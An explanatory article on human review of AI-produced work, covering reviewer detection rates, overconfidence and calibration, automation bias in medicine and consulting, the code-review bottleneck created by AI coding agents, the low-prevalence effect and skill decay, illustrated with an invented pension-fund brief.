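# Human review of AI-produced work: when a second reviewer helps and how to divide the effort

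## What is review of AI-produced work, and why has it become scarce?

Human review of AI-produced work means that a person examines what an AI system has written, calculated or coded before anyone relies on it. The reviewer may be the person who asked for the work, a colleague, or a specialist whose signature the rules require. Organisations often call this keeping a "human in the loop", a phrase that doesn't specify what the human does. Editors, auditors and senior doctors checked other people's work long before language models, and much of what they learned still applies. But an AI system can now produce in a minute a draft that used to take someone a day, while checking that draft against its sources still takes a person about as long as it did before.

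### One brief, from draft to user

In an invented example, an analyst at a pension fund asks an AI system for a one-page brief on a listed supermarket chain, with ten figures from the company's annual filings. The draft gives last year's revenue as $4.7 billion, but the filing shows $4.2 billion. The $4.7 billion is from the next column, which covers the year before. The analyst is the first reviewer, the person who checks the AI's draft first and often the one who asked for it. She looks up six of the ten figures and corrects a wrong store count, but does not check the revenue. A colleague then reads the same page as second reviewer. If he also misses the revenue error, the fund's investment committee receives a brief with an escaped error, which is an error that passes every check and reaches the person who uses the work.

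A single brief says little about how good the checking was, so suppose the fund produces a hundred of them and 20 contain an error that matters, one each. The error rate, written *q*, is the share of AI drafts that contain such an error, here 0.20. (Someone has to decide what "matters" before anyone can measure *q*: a stray comma doesn't, half a billion dollars of revenue does.) A reviewer's detection rate, *d*, is the share of the errors present that the reviewer finds. If the analyst's is 0.6, she catches 12 of the 20 and lets 8 through, so the number of escaped errors per draft after one check is

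*q*(1 − *d*) = 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08.

If her colleague finds half of the 8 errors that reach him, 4 remain. He may find fewer than half, because errors that one careful reader has missed are probably harder than average to find, and two people with the same training may overlook the same things.

Reviewers can also raise false alarms, marking correct work as wrong. The colleague might flag an accurate debt figure because he looked at the parent company's balance sheet instead of the group's. This may waste only ten minutes, but if the analyst "corrects" the figure, the review has added an error to a page that had none. A detection rate is therefore not enough to judge a reviewer by, since someone who flagged every number would have a perfect rate but be useless as a reviewer.

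What the colleague knows when he starts also matters. His check is independent if he works from the draft and the filings without seeing the analyst's findings or verdict. It is primed if he already knows her answer, for instance because she forwarded the page with a note that the figures are fine. The draft itself has a similar influence on the analyst, known as automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

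Finally, the two reviewers may disagree. If she passes a figure and he rejects it, somebody has to settle the case. This step is called arbitration, and either a third person or the two reviewers together can do it. It is easy to leave out of the plan, but without it, an error that the second reviewer found can still go uncorrected because the first reviewer overruled him.

### Verifying and judging

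A reviewer can check the revenue figure by opening the filing, which states it. The filing doesn't settle other questions, such as whether the debt figure should include the chain's store leases, or whether a pending lawsuit buried in a note to the accounts deserves two of the brief's forty lines.

Frederickson, in *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis*, separates two kinds of work involved in combining published studies to answer a medical or policy question. Verification means checking whether an output matches a target specified beforehand, such as whether a number the AI extracted from a trial report matches the report. Judgment means choosing the target, or the trade-off, that suits the decision at hand. Confirming that a study meets a clear eligibility criterion is verification, while deciding what to do with a borderline study is judgment,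 because the right call depends on whether the team would rather read some irrelevant papers or risk losing a relevant one. Frederickson argues that adding a human reviewer doesn't resolve such cases until someone makes the decision rule explicit.

The piece is a conference abstract that sorts tasks by conceptual analysis and reports no data, so it doesn't show how often real teams confuse the two activities. The distinction still seems sound, and it changes what a second reviewer adds. In verification, a second reviewer is another chance to catch the same error, and any disagreement has a correct resolution. In judgment, a second reviewer brings another view of what the page should contain, so the two reviewers can disagree without either being wrong. They can also agree simply because they trained in the same place.

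In the arithmetic above, *q* and *d* have a firm meaning only for verification, because nobody can count "the errors present" without an answer key. A team can often make a question verifiable by writing the rule down first. Once the fund has decided that debt includes leases, a reviewer can look up whether the brief's debt figure is right.

Judgment may also be the part of the job that stays with people longest. In *Management consulting is not a thin wrapper on intelligence*, Moshtagi and Kapoor find that analysis is only the most visible part of what consulting clients pay for. AI has become much better at analysis, they write, but judgment, such as deciding which questions to ask, has proved harder to train. Clients also need someone to answer for the results when things go wrong. Their argument covers one industry, and they allow that AI may yet acquire judgment. But if they are right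 about the present, easier first drafts leave people with more to decide and vouch for.

### Why reviewers are short

Software development is a good place to find data on review because its tools record the time of every step, which shows where work piles up. A developer submits a proposed change as a pull request. Colleagues read it, comment, and perhaps ask for corrections, and then someone merges it into the shared code.

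Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard have the broadest data on this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which uses records from Jellyfish, a company that tracks the work of engineering teams. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the records cover 300 million events from more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies, from 2021 to March 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes the method. Chen and Stratton dated each company's adoption of AI from direct measures of use and from activity on the code-hosting site GitHub. They separated assistants, which complete code that a person is writing, from agents, which write and submit code on their own from an instruction. Then they compared companies before and after adoption with others that adopted at different times, a design known as difference-in-differences.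 This removes trends that all the companies share, but not the effects of other changes a company made in the month it adopted agents.

After agents arrived, lines of code rose by 30%, commits (saved sets of edits) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But the rate at which companies closed issues and epics, the tickets that track whole tasks and features, did not change significantly. The tickets had not become bigger or more complex, so that does not explain the result.

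The gain seems to have gone into review. The average time from submission to merge grew by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days according to *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026). Reviewers asked for corrections on nearly twice the share of pull requests and left 35% more comments on each. The share of employees who review code rose by 14%. An engineer quoted in *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* said that there is only ever one bottleneck at a time, and that speeding up coding moves it elsewhere.

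The 49% refers to elapsed time, and pull requests presumably spend much of that time waiting, so reviewers didn't necessarily work 49% more hours. The change in closed tickets wasn't statistically significant, but there could still have been a modest real gain. Adoption is also recent. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), 95% of the companies had agents by the end of the period, but many were still working out how to use them. Chen and Stratton accept that better AI code could shrink the bottleneck, though they don't yet see this in their data.

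He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, examined the review process more closely at a single mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within twelve months, using AI tools with no spending limit. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Over the ten months after the announcement, monthly pull requests per active developer rose to 44.3, from 21.2 in early 2025, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers' more conservative estimate of AI's effect, which compares each developer with their own earlier record and with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

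Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by automating review. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Because volume also grew, the number of pull requests without human review rose about ninefold, from roughly 11 of every 100 at the start to about 99 of the 310 that took their place (assuming the volume and coverage figures start from the same months).

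Humans also left written comments on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment held steady at around half. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month and handled the extra load by clicking "approve" about twice as often. This strongly suggests that reviewers were spreading a fixed amount of attention over more work.

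The measures that He and colleagues could check give only rough evidence of whether more errors escaped review. Reverts, the pull requests that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of the total. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", although a footnote puts it at 91% before and 85% after, so the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. As they point out, a merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient, and a revert happens only after somebody notices the problem. These figures count against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't exclude a slow build-up of defects.

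Both studies found that writing outpaced reviewing, but they differ on what happened next. Chen and Stratton's companies slowed down as reviewers sent more work back and the queue grew. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, but they went through no more rounds of revision, and a growing number of changes had no human reviewer at all. AI accounted for about half of all review comments at that company, compared with 23% in Chen and Stratton's larger sample. The company also had a public target for merged pull requests and, late in the period, began to approve some changes automatically, so it had both a reason and a way to keep changes moving. The most important difference is that Chen and Stratton measured finished software and found no clear gain, while He and colleagues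 had no ticket data. They found that pull requests nearly doubled, but could not tell whether customers received twice as much software.

Other evidence mostly supports the idea that the gain shrinks before it reaches the user. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes a study of over 100,000 GitHub developers by researchers from MIT and the Wharton School. The study found that agents working alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by 20%.

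In open-source projects, agents' pull requests can merge quickly despite the queue for review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from every agent it examined merged faster, on average, than human ones, possibly because they were narrower in scope. Lack of review could also explain the speed, since *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without any explicit review. It is less clear how much AI itself is to blame for the missing reviews. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, the median gap in human review rates between AI and other pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it vanished once the analysis weighted by contributor. A minority of prolific contributors whose work gets little review may account for most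 of the gap.

### Two decisions

None of these studies counted the errors that got past review or measured what share of errors any reviewer caught, so they show that reviewers are scarce but not what an extra one would catch. Review managers still have to decide whether a piece of work should get another reviewer and how to divide the available review time.

In the pension fund example, these decisions compete for the same hours. If the second reviewer spends 15 minutes on each of the hundred briefs, he uses 25 hours to catch four errors, or a little over six hours per error. That is well worth it if a wrong revenue figure could ruin an investment, but a waste if the committee only skims the page. Below a certain error rate, called the break-even error rate, even a single check isn't worth the time it takes. The same 25 hours might also do more good elsewhere. The analyst could use them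 to look up all ten figures instead of six, or the second reviewer could skip the routine briefs and read the twenty most likely to be wrong, if someone can tell which those are.

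## How well do people know when they have made a mistake?

The easiest way to choose which work gets a second reviewer is to let the first reviewer ask for one whenever she has doubts, so that nobody rechecks work she is sure of. But this depends on people having doubts when they have made a mistake. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether they do, first on unaided work and more recently on work done with AI.

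### Confidence against accuracy

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. A perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments is right on about 70% of them (Koch, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026). The table shows an invented example of imperfect calibration, in which the pension fund's analyst has worked out 200 difficult financial ratios herself and noted how sure she is of each.

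| Stated confidence | Ratios | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 70% | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 90% | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 100% | 40 | 36 | 90% |

She got 150 of the 200 ratios right, or 75%, but her average confidence was 83%. Even among the ratios she was certain of, one in ten was wrong. Still, she was right more often when she was surer. Researchers measure this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that she was surer of a randomly chosen correct ratio than of a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Her AUC is 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 would mean she was surer of every correct ratio than of any wrong one.

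AUC, which measures how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, matters more than calibration for choosing which work to check again. If a reviewer overstated her confidence by 20 points every time, her manager could subtract 20 and still know which answers she was least sure of. If she were equally sure of her right and wrong answers, no adjustment would help the manager choose which ones to check.

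"Overconfidence" can refer to three different faults. The analyst may overestimate her score, expecting 180 correct ratios when she has 150. She may overrate herself against her colleagues. Or she may be too sure of single answers, as with the four she called certain and got wrong. People can have one fault without the others. If she guesses 180 for herself and 190 for each of her colleagues, she has overestimated her score but ranked herself below them.

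### Errors in one's own work

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has studied these questions in spreadsheets, where you can usually tell whether a cell is right. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) draws on 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, they got 3.9% of the cells wrong. Programmers do about as well, with errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines across four large collections of industry data.

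A few percent per cell becomes a serious problem when a result depends on many cells. If each of *N* cells has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

With an error rate *e* of 0.039 per cell, the chance of at least one error is about 63% for 25 cells and 98% for 100. Real errors aren't fully independent, as the formula assumes, but its results are roughly consistent with intensive inspections of 85 working spreadsheets, which found errors in 94% of them. Ordinary care doesn't bring the error rate down to an acceptable level, according to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008).

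People who build spreadsheets make errors far more often than they expect. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, asked 80 students of information systems to build a two-year income statement from a written description, 35 of them alone and the others in groups of three. Those working alone put their chance of having made an error at 18% on average, but 86% of them had made one. The groups did much better, with errors in 27% of their spreadsheets, though they expected errors in only 13%. After one class saw the results, well over half of the students who had worked alone still raised their hands to say they were among the few who had got it right.

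People may underestimate their errors partly because they don't calculate how the chance of a mistake grows with the number of cells. In a second experiment, 55 students estimated, on average, a 12.5% chance of getting any single cell wrong. Over the 42 cells of one task, that implies a 99.6% chance of at least one error. Yet, averaged over two tasks, the same students put the chance of an error anywhere in a spreadsheet at only 49% before they began and 38% after they finished. Panko attributes the drop to the errors they caught while working. People remember the errors they have fixed but can't see how many are left, so correcting a few makes the work feel safer.

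However, these students did not think they were better than their classmates. After finishing, those who had not been warned about the tasks estimated, on average, a 31% chance that they had made an error and a 23% chance that others had. Students in the first experiment had rated themselves above others, so the tendency to do this seems less consistent than the tendency to believe one's own work is correct.

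People who check work for errors still miss many of them. Panko reports that in nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, people who inspected spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. In one study, experienced developers searched for 14 errors of varying difficulty. Half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, three had rates below 10%, and no developer found all 14. Proofreaders catch 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones, while single inspectors of program code find 20% to 40% of its errors. When Panko compared individuals with teams of three on the same spreadsheet, individuals found 63% of the errors and teams found 83%.

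The usual explanation for why people miss their own errors is that they read what they meant to write. Panko's account of human thinking is consistent with this. He says the brain builds a coherent picture from partial information without any sign that it has done so, and often answers an easier question than the one asked. He borrows an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Someone who checks that answer by adding a dollar to ten cents gets $1.10 and feels sure it is right, because the check repeats the misreading.

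Omissions are hard to see for a similar reason. In one of Panko's tasks, students priced a wall that crews of two would build over three eight-hour days. In an experiment with this task, 53% of all errors were omissions, nearly always of the number of workers, days or hours. Panko attributes this unusually high share to the task's wording, which overloaded people's memory. Someone who forgot to multiply by two will probably miss the error when rereading, because nothing on the page looks wrong. A colleague who starts from the task description may notice it, but may also forget the same factor.

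The size of the author's handicap is less certain. The inspection figures above come largely from experiments in which people searched for errors in material someone else supplied. A direct test would give the same pages to their authors and to strangers, but Panko's figures don't include that comparison.

In a 1984 study that Panko describes, Allwood watched people solve statistical problems and found that many of the errors they never detected had aroused no suspicion. They caught some others only because they had paused to check for no particular reason. Panko (2008), in *Thinking is Bad*, calls this unawareness "error blindness". It is a problem for any system that relies on the worker's unease to prompt a check.

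### When an AI does part of the work

People who build a spreadsheet may remember which steps they were unsure of, but people who use an AI system can get an answer without working through any steps. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, tested how well people judge their own performance when they use AI. They gave 246 people in the United States 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to prompt ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) at least once per problem. On average, participants solved 12.98 problems but believed they had solved 16.50, an overestimate of about three and a half that the researchers round to four.

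Participants also showed the other two faults. The average participant claimed to have outperformed about 69% of the others, when the true average has to be near 50%. Their confidence in single answers averaged 82 out of 100 when they were correct and 77 when they were wrong. The scale ran from "unsure" to "certain", so 77 isn't strictly a probability, but a five-point difference does little to help a reviewer tell correct answers from wrong ones. The participants' AUC values peaked at around 0.6.

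Participants may have been judging themselves largely by their opinion of ChatGPT. On average, they guessed that it would have solved 17.74 problems on its own. It averaged 13.65 in 100 test runs, slightly more than the participants scored while using it. Participants who reported a better technical understanding of AI overestimated their own scores somewhat more, though the correlation was only 0.21.

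The often-quoted gain of about three points is less certain than the overestimate because it comes from a comparison with 3,543 people who solved the same problems without AI in an earlier study and averaged 9.45. The claim that overestimation was greater with AI, about double in the researchers' statistical model, rests on the same comparison, and the two samples may have differed in other ways. A second study with 452 people replicated the findings, according to the abstract of the published version, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* presumably describes this second study when it reports that half of the participants worked without AI and that accurate self-assessment earned extra pay.

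AI may make self-assessment harder. Koch summarises an experiment with 301 participants in which longer explanations from an AI made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In another experiment, people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence the AI expressed, even after the AI was gone. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, cite theoretical arguments that instant answers remove the friction that makes people monitor their own thinking. However, they looked only for harms, and only 21 of the 584 empirical papers they reviewed concern AI. Most of those 21 rely on self-reports.

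*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no such harm in an experiment where 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a final test with a maximum of six. Every group underestimated its scores, by an average of 0.93 points in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with AI and no further help. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. Confidence also separated right from wrong answers better than in the law-test study, with an average AUC of 0.75 and 0.70 in those two groups. These averages leave out nearly half of the people in the two groups, because the AUC can't be calculated for anyone who got every answer right or every answer wrong. Still, the predictions are evidence that AI doesn't always inflate people's opinion of their work.

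### The speedup illusion

People also misjudge how long tasks take with AI. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 1,237 people either predicted how long simple tasks would take or carried them out. The tasks included finding spelling errors in a sentence and explaining how to boil an egg. Predictions for unaided work were accurate on average, but tasks done with AI took almost a minute longer than predicted. AI made the work feel easier, by 0.61 points on a seven-point effort scale, and the researchers suspect that people mistake less effort for less time.

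The same team extended the work in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. On the easier versions of the tasks, using AI added ten seconds. People predicted that AI-assisted work would take 43.3 seconds on average, but writing the prompt alone took 48.7 and dealing with the response another 37.6, so they seem to have overlooked the time needed to read the answer. Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so the studies show a mismatch between averages but not how wrong any one person was. They also cover only tasks that take less than five minutes.

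*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the research organisation METR, found a similar gap in skilled work. It recruited 16 developers who had contributed to their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. They forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they estimated a 20% cut, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. A participant writing on domenic.me gives the 95% confidence interval as roughly 2% to 40% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even the lower end is far from a 20% saving.

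The developers had recorded their own working time for each task, but each of them did any given task only once, either with AI or without, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and is weak evidence about the much stronger systems in use now. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up developers even in this setting. Developers may well keep misjudging how AI affects their speed even if better tools end the slowdown, because they still won't see what the work would have been like without AI.

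These experiments were about time, and none measured whether people noticed an AI's errors. In Yu and colleagues' studies, people could predict how fast they would work alone, but their predictions were wrong when a machine did part of the work. If the same holds for errors, someone who knows her own weak spots may still have little idea where an AI-assisted draft is weak.

### How general is overconfidence?

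Some of the best-known evidence for overconfidence is partly an artefact. The Dunning-Kruger effect, described in 1999, is that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most, while the most skilled slightly underestimate themselves. Suppose that everyone in a class guesses that they did better than 70% of the others. The bottom quarter, who on average did better than about 12.5%, overrate themselves by 57.5 points, while the top quarter underrate themselves by 17.5. The pattern appears even though nobody has more insight than anybody else. Luck adds to it, because people who score lowest on a test have often done worse than usual, and their guesses reflect how they usually do.

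Fernandes and colleagues tried to get around this with a model that separates a bias everyone shares from noise in people's self-assessments. With this model, they found the Dunning-Kruger effect in the earlier sample without AI but not among the ChatGPT users. They allow that AI may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware of how they had done. This dispute is about which people are the most overconfident. People still overestimated themselves on average, which is what matters to a manager who wants to know whether people notice their own errors.

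A more serious qualification is that when tasks get harder, people's accuracy falls but their confidence falls only slightly. Panko calls this the most consistent finding in laboratory research on overconfidence. On easy tasks, people are less overconfident and sometimes do better than they think. The underestimates in *Designing Against Deskilling* may be an example, if its test was easy. Reviewers' confidence is therefore least reliable on hard items, where a second check would probably find the most mistakes.

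Calibration can also improve with feedback. Expert bridge players are well calibrated, and they see how each hand turns out and analyse it in detail. Blackjack dealers don't need to study the outcome of each deal, and they are no better calibrated at blackjack than lay people. According to Panko's summary of this research, experts become well calibrated only where they receive consistent and detailed feedback on their errors. Experience without such feedback may even make calibration worse. In the third study by Yu and colleagues, people who had completed two tasks with AI were more convinced afterwards that it saved time. They chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started without it.

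Someone who checks AI drafts usually gets feedback more like the dealer's than the bridge player's. The analyst learns that she approved a wrong revenue figure only if a colleague or the investment committee notices the error and tells her.

### What a reviewer's doubt can decide

A piece of work should get a second check if the first reviewer doubts it, but a check that was already due shouldn't be cancelled because she is confident. Suppose the analyst in the table asks for a second check of every ratio that she rated below 90%. Her colleague then receives half of the ratios, containing 34 of the 50 errors. A random selection of the same size would contain about 25. The analyst's ratings therefore provide a useful gain for almost no effort, but 16 errors remain in the half that nobody checks again, including four in ratios she was certain about. With an AUC nearer 0.6, as in the law-test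 experiment, even more errors would go unchecked.

The remaining errors would also be the ones that had seemed least suspicious, and a team that never checks confident work can't find out how many there are. The colleague could look up a few of the ratios she called certain. If one in ten kept turning out wrong, she would have the kind of feedback bridge players get, and could start writing 90% where she used to write 100%.

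Telling people about past error rates can help correct their confidence before they start. In his second experiment, Panko told half of the students that 80% of earlier students had made errors on one task and 40% on the other. Before starting, the warned students put their own chance of error at 56% on average, compared with 37% among the others. Seven of the 28 warned students (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with two of the 27 others (7%), but these numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference. Three-quarters of the warned students still handed in at least one wrong spreadsheet.

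## How many of an AI's errors does one reviewer catch?

The pension fund example assumed that the analyst caught 60% of the AI's errors. To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know where the errors are, so they usually plant some. Biro and colleagues (2025) did this with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area, who edited AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The medical information service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with each error, a detection rate of 25% to 35%. All but one of the doctors sent at least one faulty reply, according to Medical Economics. 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

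The people in Panko's spreadsheet inspections found about 60% of the errors, but they knew their job was to find them. Most people reading an AI's draft are more like the doctors, whose job was to answer patients.

### Editing instead of rethinking

For each error, seven to nine doctors out of 20 (35% to 45%) sent the faulty draft unedited, and roughly four to eight others edited it but left the mistake in or only half corrected it. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, would produce this result. A doctor writing from scratch has to decide what the patient needs to hear, but one reviewing a draft may only check whether each sentence is acceptable, and so overlook a missing warning. However, no group in the experiment wrote replies from scratch, so nobody knows how many of the doctors would have made the same mistakes unaided.

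Reviewers can reduce the draft's influence by forming an opinion before reading it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested ways of combining 70 clinicians with an AI on diagnoses. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. On average, then, clinicians still benefited when they read the AI's answer first, though an average can hide harm in the cases where the AI was wrong.

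### Deferring to a wrong answer

Automation bias goes further than anchoring, because the reviewer gives up a judgment she would otherwise have made. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls a radiology study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of this bias. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

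| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, so the gap includes both the help from the correct ones and the harm from the wrong ones.

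The same problem affects doctors who use language models, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could optionally consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received the model's unmodified recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Scores for diagnostic reasoning averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

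Those averages cover all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If the second group did as well on those three as the first group did, it got only about 62% of the flawed cases right. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from bad advice and how much from the absence of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a no-AI baseline, and wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below it.

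People may not notice when AI makes their judgments worse. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students worked on diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy didn't change, so they could tell that it had influenced them, but apparently not whether it had helped.

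A warning at the right moment seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated the advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval is wide enough that the benefit could be trivial, but the result suggests that the physicians without the warnings could have resisted more of the errors.

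### Mistakes in good prose

People often suspect that language models make automation bias worse because they write so fluently. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The best-known related evidence is from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They designed one task to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment. The spreadsheet seemed to point to one answer, but details in the interviews changed it.

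About 84% of the consultants without AI got the answer right, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. On average, AI users were 19 percentage points less likely to be right, and a short training session in using GPT-4 didn't help. Yet graders rated the AI users' written recommendations higher for quality, even when the answer was wrong, so a manager who judged the recommendations by how well they read would have preferred some of the wrong ones.

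The consultants used GPT-4 as it was in spring 2023. Current systems could probably solve that case, so the 19-point difference is a poor guide to how often consultants go wrong with AI today. The experiment is still useful evidence of how people perform when they use a model for tasks beyond its limits, wherever those limits now are.

Citations can make a wrong answer persuasive too. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites its sources. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, read CORA's answers, judged whether each source supported them, and then gave final answers. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they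 judged that no source supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they judged that at least one did.

These numbers are small, and because the citations weren't assigned at random, the wrong answers that seemed to have support may simply have been subtler. But these physicians were doing what reviewers should do, reading the source before accepting the claim. A reviewer can check the revenue figure by opening the filing, because the filing states it, but a passage from a dermatology textbook may be accurate and relevant and still not settle which of two treatments suits the patient.

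### When errors are rare

Errors are common in studies that plant them, at 12 in 40 or three in six. They may be much rarer in everyday use, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, where someone looks for a target among distractors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment of this kind, by Wolfe and colleagues. When targets fell from 50% of trials to 1%, the share that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners also show the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

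For an AI that improves over time, this offsets part of the gain. In Wolfe's numbers, the escaped errors per item, *q*(1 − *d*), are

0.50 × 0.07 = 0.035 with common targets, and
0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003 with rare ones.

Targets became 50 times rarer, but misses became only about 12 times rarer. A team that moves to a more accurate AI should expect fewer missed errors in total, but it can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of errors as before.

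Researchers offer two explanations for why people miss rare targets, and each would call for a different remedy. People may need more evidence before they report a target, since "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, so a reviewer might notice an odd figure and let it go. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) examines this change in threshold across many experiments. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) applies the same idea to people who label images of blood cells, and warns that extra labels may not average the bias away. Alternatively, people may stop paying attention, so a reviewer might never take in the odd figure. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for common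 or rare targets, and attribute most missed rare targets to mind wandering.

Most remedies have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms.

It is uncertain how far this applies to documents. Skimming a brief for anything that looks wrong is close to visual search, but looking up every figure requires less vigilance, so the prevalence effect should do less harm there.

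### Skills that fade

A reviewer also needs to know the work well enough to see that something is wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation may cause reviewers to lose this knowledge. It discusses industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated what they could and left people to watch the machine and take over when it failed. But skills deteriorate without use, and people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often. After some time monitoring, an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one, yet he has to take over when something unusual has happened and the job needs more skill than normal.

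Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of monitors would lack the experience of the first, who had learned to run the plant by hand. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Making monitors keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer could likewise tick a box beside each figure without taking it in.

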